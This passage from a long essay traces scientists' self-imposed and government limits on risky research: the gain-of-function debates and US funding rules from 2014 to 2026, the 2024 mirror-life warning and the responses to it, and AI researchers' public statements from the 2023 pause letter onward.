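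Epstein, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks the most important condition was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never evolve naturally, studying it protects nobody, and it could cause an outbreak only by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

### Two statements in one month

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a run of accidents. In June, a lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. On 1 July, someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. News then broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the safest in the world.

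About twenty people, most of them academics, met that month in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss laboratory safety. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had helped to organise the meeting before most of the accidents became public. Some wanted to demand a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments. Others thought that was too hostile to research and wanted only a rigorous study of risks and benefits. Their two-paragraph statement combined both proposals, asking researchers to curtail the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until someone had assessed the risks and benefits quantitatively and objectively and compared the experiments with safer ones. Hundreds of scientists signed it.

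The Cambridge Working Group (2014) wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American academic and government laboratories. The number is alarming but not very informative, because an incident is not necessarily an infection and hardly any of these laboratories worked with a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

Lipsitch had a better argument, which he and a colleague had published earlier that year. Even a small chance of infection per laboratory adds up over many laboratories and years, and with these viruses one infection could start a pandemic. Suppose each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a worker catching the virus, and one in ten such infections spreads out of control. Ten laboratories working for ten years then have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection, and about a 2 per cent chance of starting a pandemic.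 If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected death toll is 200,000. If the chance of a laboratory infection is a tenth as high, the expected death toll is 20,000.

Much therefore depended on the infection rate, and some prominent virologists said Lipsitch had misread the data on it and exaggerated the danger.

He also doubted the benefits. Virologists had once put a mutation for drug resistance into a common flu strain and found that it crippled the virus. The strain kept evolving in the wild until the same mutation became an advantage, and a drug-resistant flu carrying it spread worldwide. If a mutation can have opposite effects in two versions of one strain, a list of mutations found dangerous in the laboratory may mislead the people who monitor wild viruses. Kawaoka disagreed. He said the ferret experiments had already produced useful advice, including that countries should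 stockpile bird flu vaccine, and that the safer methods could not replace the experiments.

Within weeks, Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, replied on the podcast *This Week in Virology*, announcing that he would set up a website called Scientists for Science. "We will just say we don't agree" about needing a risk-benefit analysis, he said. The published statement was more polite. Its signatories expressed confidence that scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely, called the research essential and asked for an open debate. There were hundreds of them, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had led the pause two years before.

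Its main argument against the Cambridge group's demand was that the results of such research are often unexpected and build up slowly, so "risk-benefit analyses are difficult to assess accurately" (quoted in CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*). This is true of most basic science. But if nobody can estimate the benefits well enough to compare them with the risks, it is hard to see how the signatories knew the research was essential.

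Ian Lipkin, another Columbia virologist, signed both statements. He could do so without much inconsistency, since a person can believe that laboratories can do this work safely and still want someone to check. The two statements were closer than the groups' rhetoric suggested. Dickson Despommier, one of Racaniello's co-hosts, had wondered aloud whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like" in its view of science.

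### Critics who do not do the experiments

Hardly anyone in the Cambridge group would have lost an experiment if the government had taken its advice, so their statement was weaker evidence of sincerity than Fouchier's pause. A few signatories' colleagues might have gained. Charles Stack, a charter member, wrote in a public comment published by NIH (2014) that money for such experiments would be better spent on monitoring animals for dangerous germs, developing a universal flu vaccine and vaccinating vulnerable people. Researchers in those areas would have welcomed the money, but the prospect was remote and a poor reason to start a public fight with virologists.

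The virologists had a much more direct interest, because their own grants and reputations depended on the experiments they were judging. Robert Pollack said the same situation had made biologists in the 1970s blind to the risks of their own work. The virologists also objected on principle to any outside direction. "You cannot tell scientists what to work on," Racaniello said, because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. This is a persuasive reason for governments to fund a wide range of research, but it does not show that they should fund an experiment that could start a pandemic.

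Their best argument was that outsiders didn't understand the work. Virologists did know more than Lipsitch about what happens inside a containment laboratory and what a mutation does to a virus. But the dispute was about how often laboratory workers become infected, how far an infection would spread, and whether the results would help anyone prepare for a pandemic. Biosafety officers, epidemiologists and health officials arguably know at least as much about these questions as virologists do.

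In the recombinant DNA debate, the scientists doing the experiments raised the alarm, and specialists in infection later reassured them. In the gain-of-function debate, an epidemiologist was worried while the experimenters were calm. The two cases suggest that people outside the laboratory are worth consulting whether or not the experimenters are worried.

### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe diseases caused by coronaviruses. Testing natural viruses could continue unless it was likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public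 health or national security". Officials could only encourage a voluntary pause in projects that already had federal money or were privately funded.

The pause was to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy, which was close to what the Cambridge group had asked for. Racaniello was appalled and asked on social media why the government thought it should "STOP research on deadly pathogens".

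Coronavirus researchers made the more specific complaint that the pause covered work that would not necessarily make a virus more dangerous to people. Ordinary mice do not fall ill with MERS, so Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina was adapting the virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. The pause applied because the adapted virus would cause worse disease in a mammal. NIH responded to such complaints by exempting some projects. Collins said in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

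Twenty-one projects are a tiny share of what NIH funds, and Imperiale estimates that only about a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest gain-of-function work. But the effects reached many other virologists. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant on hold for a few months, although he worked with a low-risk flu strain. At Johns Hopkins University, all of Andrew Pekosz's laboratory work on seasonal flu stopped too. He was not proposing to make a new virus, and he suspects that reviewers misunderstood the project.

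In 2017, Seema Lakdawala's new laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh received some weakened bird flu viruses. The university's biosafety officers thought the viruses fell under special federal regulations and had the police confiscate them. The FBI called her, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually agreed that the viruses were not dangerous, while the university says it followed all appropriate protocols. Lakdawala now avoids some experiments that she thinks could matter for public health, though no rule requires her to. A count of paused grants does not include this kind of loss.

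The government had planned to finish in less than a year but took more than three. It held two public symposia and hired Gryphon Scientific, which delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. The biosecurity board made its recommendations a month later. On 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House published guidance based on them, and the health department put it into effect that December. Virologists who had accepted a 60-day pause in 2012 because it was short now had good reason to distrust the next one.

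### Four projects in seven years

The 2017 rules replaced the list of viruses with a definition. They covered any experiment likely to enhance a pathogen until it could both spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, whichever germ the researchers started with. A committee in the health department would review such proposals, weigh risks against benefits, and either block them or let NIH fund them. The rules exempted surveillance of natural viruses and work needed to make vaccines.

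Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that officials have to judge from reasonable expectations, because it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether anyone should have started it.

The committee reviewed only four proposals before 2025. Two were left over from the funding pause, and it approved both in 2018 after changes to make them safer and more useful. A third, submitted in 2019, got money only for the parts that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The committee turned down the fourth in 2024.

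The fourth was almost certainly a rejected proposal that an anonymous scientist described to Undark. The scientist's team had found mutations that probably helped the Covid-19 virus to thrive in people, and had put them into a weakened version of the original virus. In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to study why the mutations had this effect. NIH's expert panel wanted to fund the work, but NIH sent it for special review over the team's objections. There was no template for the application, so "we had to craft what we thought they wanted", the scientist said. The proposal was rejected in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

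The procedure was miserable for the few researchers who went through it, yet it may have missed most of the work it was meant to catch. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same place, and some probably misunderstood the term. Even so, their answers are hard to reconcile with fewer than one review a year. People who had helped design the policy were surprised by how little anyone used it.

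The weak point was the first step, because proposals reached the health department's committee only if NIH, which had already judged them worth funding, decided that they fitted the definition. The most important case was a grant for bat coronavirus research, part of which paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there combined parts of different bat viruses and tested the results in mice that carried a human protein. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 rules applied, but it required the work to stop if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This suggests that NIH staff recognized that the experiments could go wrong and chose to handle that risk themselves.

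### After Covid-19

The pandemic began in the same city in late 2019. NIH has said that the viruses in the project it funded were too different from the Covid-19 virus to have produced it. Nobody has shown conclusively whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or in a laboratory. Most scientists who have taken a public position favour an animal source, while several American agencies, including intelligence agencies, have favoured a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence.

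Some scientists damaged their case by claiming too much certainty. In March 2020 a letter in *The Lancet* said researchers had "overwhelmingly" concluded that the virus came from wildlife. Fauci and Collins had taken part in private discussions that acknowledged a laboratory leak was possible. The public learned of these discussions more than a year later, and only after a lawsuit. Laura Kahn, who studied science and security at Princeton University, told Undark that prominent virologists had made the idea taboo and had failed to ask whether their own field might be responsible.

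At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Fauci and Senator Rand Paul shouted at each other about whether NIH had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. They meant different things by the term. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to decide that the rules didn't cover the grant. But Fauci was defending his agency's judgement about its own grant, and no outside reviewer had confirmed that judgement.

In January 2023, more than 150 virologists published a commentary defending their work in journals of the American Society for Microbiology. They wrote that the evidence pointed to a natural origin for Covid-19, that oversight was already strong, and that badly drawn restrictions would leave the world less prepared for the next pandemic. The claim about oversight was the weakest, since the special committee had reviewed only three projects by then, while the warning about restrictions has held up better.

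The Biden administration issued its own rules in May 2024. They brought more studies under review than before but were narrower than a draft that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not publish details of the risky projects it approved. More seriously, Epstein noticed that the administration had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, so reviewers could in theory approve work on a pathogen that would threaten no one unless researchers built it.

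These rules were never properly tested. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace them.

### From review to prohibition

The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research" and listed seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice issued that June, the agency would end its support for such work in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend support for the rest until a new policy was ready. It would not consider requests for exceptions. Grant holders had twelve days to search their projects for any such work NIH had missed.

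By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and identified another 172 that it might suspend. At least 22 of the suspended awards were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of the disease. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so this research would not have met the 2017 definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. The new definition was much wider. It required that the research "could result in significant societal consequences", but not that the germ be able to cause a pandemic. Twelve of the tuberculosis projects were on the list because of the definition's wording on resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies examined how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

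NIH specialists had judged nearly a dozen of these studies safe, but Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, overruled them. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the specialists had been asked only to list projects that might fall under the order, and had "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding which ones did. Those are different tasks, and pausing everything while someone checks is a defensible first step. But many of the projects were still waiting a year later, which is much harder to defend.

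Lipsitch cautiously supported the order in May 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while other experts called it vague and far too broad. In July, the American Society for Microbiology led a letter of protest, arguing that the suspended research had already undergone close scrutiny.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the permanent policy dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, including work to recreate extinct pathogens or make mirror organisms. A single new board will review borderline proposals to make sure they do not fall under the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

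| | Work covered | What happens to it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals | No new federal money | Projects urgently needed for health or security |
| 2017 rules | Enhancing any germ until it could cause a pandemic | Review by the health department | Surveillance and vaccine production |
| 2025 suspensions | Seven outcomes, with any infectious agent or toxin | NIH suspends or ends support | None |
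| 2026 policy | Seven similar outcomes, with any biological agent | Ban, with review of borderline work | None for banned work; faster review in emergencies |

Researchers must now certify in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a result that may be on the banned list, they have to stop and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of future life science funding. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers certify as being in neither category.

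It is still unclear what the policy bans. Research counts as dangerous only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh these against possible benefits for new medicines. Officials could read the policy's list of seven outcomes strictly enough to cover a great deal of ordinary work on drug resistance, or use the footnote to approve almost anything with a plausible medical purpose.

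Privately funded work remains largely outside the ban, as it did in the 1970s. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must report dangerous experiments that others pay for, but according to the policy, stopping all privately funded ones would take a new law. A company that receives no federal money is only strongly encouraged to comply and warned about its chances of future funding. Computer modelling is also exempt, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern.

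The microbiology society said the new policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP he would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

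As of December 2026, the policy keeps the 2025 suspensions in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up their reviews. The deadline for the guidance is 120 days in one passage, which ended on 17 November, and 180 days in another, which end on 16 January 2027. NIH also wants to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, first issued in 1976. In August it published a draft that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public until 19 October to respond.

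### Would an early compromise have prevented the ban?

Virologists have received a good share of the blame for the ban on their work. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, published in The New Atlantis shortly before Trump's order, argues that they treated a political question as a technical one that specialists could settle among themselves. They had few allies by the time the public took an interest. On this view, the signatories of Scientists for Science faced a ban twelve years after rejecting a modest request in 2014.

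The government imposed the modest limits anyway, which is a problem for this account. It paused funding three months after the Cambridge statement, commissioned the risk-benefit analysis the group had wanted, and set up a review procedure. Racaniello and his allies opposed much of this and lost. Their opposition may have affected the field's reputation, but it did not leave the research unregulated.

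A strong reply is that a pandemic on this scale, starting in a city with a coronavirus laboratory, would have brought tighter rules however virologists had behaved. Their cooperation in 2014 would not have removed the suspicion about Wuhan. Democrats and Republicans both wanted change, and in September 2024 a Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill to move decisions about this research from NIH to an independent panel.

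But the pandemic does not explain why the rules became so harsh. The Biden administration had four years to respond to the same pandemic, and it chose to review the research rather than ban it. The ban came from a new president whose supporters distrusted the scientific establishment. Nothing flu researchers did in 2014 can explain the suspension of tuberculosis grants, either.

Earlier restraint would probably have helped most while the 2017 rules were in force. If NIH had sent the Wuhan grant to the health department's committee, the project might have gone ahead with changes, as the first two did. Fauci could then have shown the Senate a decision made by people who had not funded the work. That might not have satisfied Senator Paul, but it would have answered the charge that scientists were judging their own work. NIH bears more responsibility here than ordinary virologists, who did not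 decide which grants to send for review or choose to keep the committee anonymous.

The moderate critics did not get what they wanted either. Lipsitch had asked for an objective assessment of particular experiments, and in 2024 he nearly got rules he liked. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he said that officials could apply the policy that replaced those rules in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

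## Mirror life: researchers ask funders not to pay for their own goal

In December 2024, a group of biologists asked funders not to pay for work on making mirror organisms, which do not exist. A few of them had once hoped to make such organisms themselves. In July 2026, the American policy that banned dangerous gain-of-function research also stopped federal funding for making mirror organisms.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. In people, oak trees and bacteria, DNA contains right-handed sugars and proteins are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It would live much as an ordinary bacterium does if it were alone in a dish with food it could digest, but the way it would interact with other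 organisms makes it dangerous.

The body detects germs with sensors that fit parts of the germ as a glove fits a hand, and a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small cuts and the gut lining, and the immune system usually kills them, but it might not detect a mirror bacterium. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told The New York Times (2024) that an undetected infection would eventually overrun and kill its host. Other animals and plants rely on similar sensors. In soil or water, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and amoebae would probably be unable to digest it. Much natural food would have the wrong handedness for it, but it might survive on some simple nutrients that have no handedness.

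### From a research proposal to a warning

Biologists once thought this separation from ordinary life would make mirror organisms safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church, the Harvard geneticist, and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a contained system that would not affect other organisms. Chemists had warned in 1992 that normal life could not attack mirror organisms, but the possibility of making one seemed so remote that few people pursued the point.

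In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He also remembered that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The molecular biologists at Asilomar had made much the same mistake in 1975.

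Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that in 2019 NSF also awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the grant. China's national science foundation and the European Commission paid for related projects.

The doubts came from outside this group. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, had been looking into mirror life with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose work includes catastrophic risks. Over dinner in February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted.

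Open Philanthropy then brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. The group started with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence, and tried to disprove it. Glass, who joined in early 2024, came to fear that much of his work over the last 20 years "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe".

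### What the authors asked for

On 12 December 2024 the group published its conclusions in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, were 38 scientists from nine countries. They worked in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology, evolution, plant and animal physiology, biosecurity and the search for life on other planets. Most had started out sceptical. They concluded that mirror bacteria "should not be created", even with built-in safeguards, and made four main requests:

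- nobody should permit research whose goal is to create mirror bacteria;
- funders should say publicly that they will not support it;
- nobody should make a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins;
- governments should consider new laws, and a system for monitoring sales of some mirror materials.

They wanted research on individual mirror molecules, and most research on synthetic cells, to continue.

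The limits would end only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had a vague end condition too, but its signatories, unlike Adamala and colleagues, wanted to resume their work and did so within months.

The mirror life researchers were also willing to accept laws, unlike the biologists who lobbied against Senator Kennedy's bill in 1977 and the flu researchers who hoped to head off government action in 2012. No regulator was threatening to restrict mirror biology in 2024, so they probably weren't trying to forestall regulation.

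### What they gave up

Adamala had wanted to make what she called "a second tree of life", but she and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells after the discussions. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse name Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, as another author who had hoped to help create mirror life. The article that Adamala and Kay co-wrote says only that the group included researchers whose long-term goal had been to create mirror bacteria.

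But that goal was at least ten years away, and the NSF grant was already five years old. Glass could keep building ordinary synthetic cells. Sebastian Oehm, another author, co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, which the recommendations don't restrict. The immunologists, ecologists and plant biologists had no mirror-cell projects to lose. So only a few authors gave up a real ambition.

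The researchers stopped early, when little money had been invested. James Smith, a co-author who now runs the group's follow-up organisation, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that making mirror life might cost another $500 million to $1 billion. The NSF grant was less than 1 per cent of that. If a company had already spent $400 million, it would have staff, investors and patents to protect, and perhaps patients waiting for a drug. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass said he could imagine such a company promising to contain its mirror life and asking everyone to trust it.

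Stopping would also achieve less by then. Once a mirror bacterium existed, other laboratories could copy the method even if the original samples were destroyed, and Adamala and colleagues think removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) similarly argue for prevention over trying to stop the spread of something that already exists.

The drawback of acting early is that nobody has good evidence yet about the harm or the benefits. Restraint is also easy while the goal is out of reach, so it is weak evidence that people will hold to it later. Adamala's decision will look more impressive if she keeps to it once mirror cells are within reach and someone offers to fund them.

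### Two years of responses

Several meetings on mirror life took place in 2025, including ones in Paris, Manchester and Tokyo. Participants at a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it posed no severe risk. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the authors' recommendations in September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

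In February 2026 the American security organisation NTI and the Chinese arms control association CACDA issued a joint statement that mirror organisms "should never be created" (NTI, 2026). The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in March of a possible "catastrophic threat to humanity", but none of these statements was binding on laboratories.

Some funders adopted limits. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar policy in November 2025. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium even on work aimed directly at mirror life.

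The American funding ban that followed in July carries penalties but does not cover most privately funded work. That gap matters less for mirror life than it did for recombinant DNA in 1977, because no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism and the known projects were publicly funded. It would matter a great deal if a company became interested in making one.

Fewer people have independently checked the authors' conclusions than the number of reports and meetings suggests. Several authors helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund (MBDF), the non-profit that Smith runs. The fund requested the workshop that the US National Academies held in September 2025. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, and two of that group's four co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the 2024 article. So did Matthew Nicotra, a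 co-author of *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in November. It's natural for governments to consult the people who know most about a new subject, but when those people repeat their earlier conclusions, that isn't further evidence.

### Who paid for the warning

Open Philanthropy was involved from the beginning. Its staff began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks around 2016, and one staff member suggested looking at mirror life. It funded Esvelt's research from 2019 and convened the scientists. Its staff member James Wagstaff went with Relman to persuade Glass. Open Philanthropy also recommended $250,000 for fellowships to the anniversary conference where participants signed the entreaty. Now called Coefficient Giving, it helps to fund MBDF, as do Sloan and Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations.

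Public money played a smaller part. An NIH grant and MBDF together supported a governance meeting that drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The J. Craig Venter Institute, where Glass works, says that it and its staff received no funding for the research behind the warning.

A foundation that worries about catastrophes therefore chose the question and helped choose who would answer it, which is a good reason for other people to check the answer. The foundation's role doesn't explain why so many specialists changed their minds, since most of them had no stake in mirror life and would have lost nothing by telling Relman he was wrong.

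### How speculative is the danger?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the case that mirror life would evade the immune system is weak. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. Other critics point out that the sugars on cell surfaces, including those of germs, come in both forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

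Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". He later put the threat at "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity.

Timothy Hand, a Pittsburgh immunologist and one of the 38 authors, at first had a doubt like Perrin's. The immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he saw no reason why a mirror shape should defeat it. He changed his mind after considering what has to happen before the body makes antibodies. Certain cells must detect an invader and take hold of it, and they do both with molecules that are left- or right-handed. Perrin's examples don't settle whether those steps would work against a living, multiplying mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, but those experiments didn't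 test living mirror cells either.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has run computer simulations that suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. It is now offering grants for experiments on antibiotics and the immune system that use only mirror molecules. The results could raise or lower the estimate of risk considerably, but they can't show how mirror bacteria would fare in a forest or an ocean. The only direct test of that would be to release some. The researchers' condition for lifting the limits may therefore be impossible to meet in full. This is a less serious fault than it would be in a moratorium on valuable work, because the main practical use anyone has proposed for mirror bacteria is making molecules that chemists can already make in other ways.

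### Does publicity help the wrong people?

Church signed the warning, but he does not think restraint among scientists is enough. He has said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), he would rather track purchases of the materials, much as companies that sell DNA already screen orders for dangerous sequences.

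If published research is already enough to start from, a long report on feasibility and risk might further help someone trying to create mirror life. The authors briefed the White House, the National Security Agency and several other governments before publishing. They could have stopped there, but the idea had been public since 1992, and they could hardly ask funders around the world to refuse a kind of research without saying why. A shorter report would have revealed less, but it would also have given sceptical biologists less to check.

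For now, the best protection against mirror life is that creating it would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The UN board expects continued progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. Publicity will then be riskier than it was in 2024, and controls on materials will be more useful.

### Where to draw the line

Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones because natural enzymes can't easily break them down, which makes them promising drugs. Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on this research. Oehm thinks the subject is easier than most because "mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous", while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful.

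The mirror ribosome is the hard case. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs more efficiently than chemists do now. It would also be a large step towards a mirror organism, and Adamala wants researchers to stop before they make the ribosome. MBDF and Carnegie organised a summit in Singapore in September 2026, which Founders Pledge described as the leading near-term chance to build agreement on prohibiting mirror ribosomes.

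This would require researchers to give up more than a distant goal, and much of the burden would fall on people who never signed the warning. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that it is crucial to distinguish them from mirror molecules. His laboratory makes mirror molecules, so he has an obvious interest in that distinction. But it is also where the original promise to leave useful research alone becomes harder to keep.

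Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if researchers never put one into a cell. He proposes starting with a moratorium on work whose stated aim is to help create mirror cells. Almost everyone could agree to that, partly because it would stop almost no research, since a chemist building a mirror ribosome can truthfully say it is for making drugs.

A rule based on what people make, regardless of why, would be harder to evade. One proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not anything close to a whole genome. Oehm argues for drawing such a line well short of a living organism, because a small violation of a line drawn just before the final step could produce one. The earlier the line, the more medical research it will stop, and the more its supporters will need to show that chemists can make the same drugs without a mirror ribosome.

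## AI researchers' public statements, from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 employees' letter

Unlike mirror life, AI was already a commercial product when researchers asked for a pause. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three other prominent statements had followed by July 2026.

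| | Request | Addressed to | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories refused | Over 30,000 people, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Leading academics and the heads of all three companies |
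| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody in particular | Leading academics and public figures, but none of the three heads |
| July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | The US government | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the head of Anthropic |

The heads of the three companies signed neither of the texts that would have stopped their own work.

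### The 2023 pause letter

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked for a "public and verifiable" pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue during the pause and that companies could keep selling their existing systems. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also asked governments for new regulators, more money for safety research and liability rules for harm caused by AI.

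Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed the 2023 pause letter. But very few of the signatories could have paused anything, because only a handful of companies were able to train a system more powerful than GPT-4.

The GPT-4 ceiling was also convenient for some signatories. OpenAI had already reached it, so a pause would have given its competitors time to catch up. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. He had been warning about AI for years and may well have been sincere, but the limit would have held back OpenAI much more than xAI.

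No company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI could have agreed to much of the request with little change to its plans. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that development seemed to speed up.

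The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had worked much better, but several of its signatories were stopping their own experiments. Most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop, and outsiders had no reliable way to find out what a company was training.

### Extinction and superintelligence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, another neural network pioneer, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

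The sentence included no request for action, so it put very little burden on the companies. An executive could agree with all of it and still think the safest course was for his own company to develop the technology first.

About a week later, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but the summit did not limit anyone's research. The earlier statement probably helped to interest heads of government, though the sudden popularity of ChatGPT had also interested them.

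The October 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. One condition for lifting the ban, strong public support, resembles what Science for the People had wanted for recombinant DNA. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

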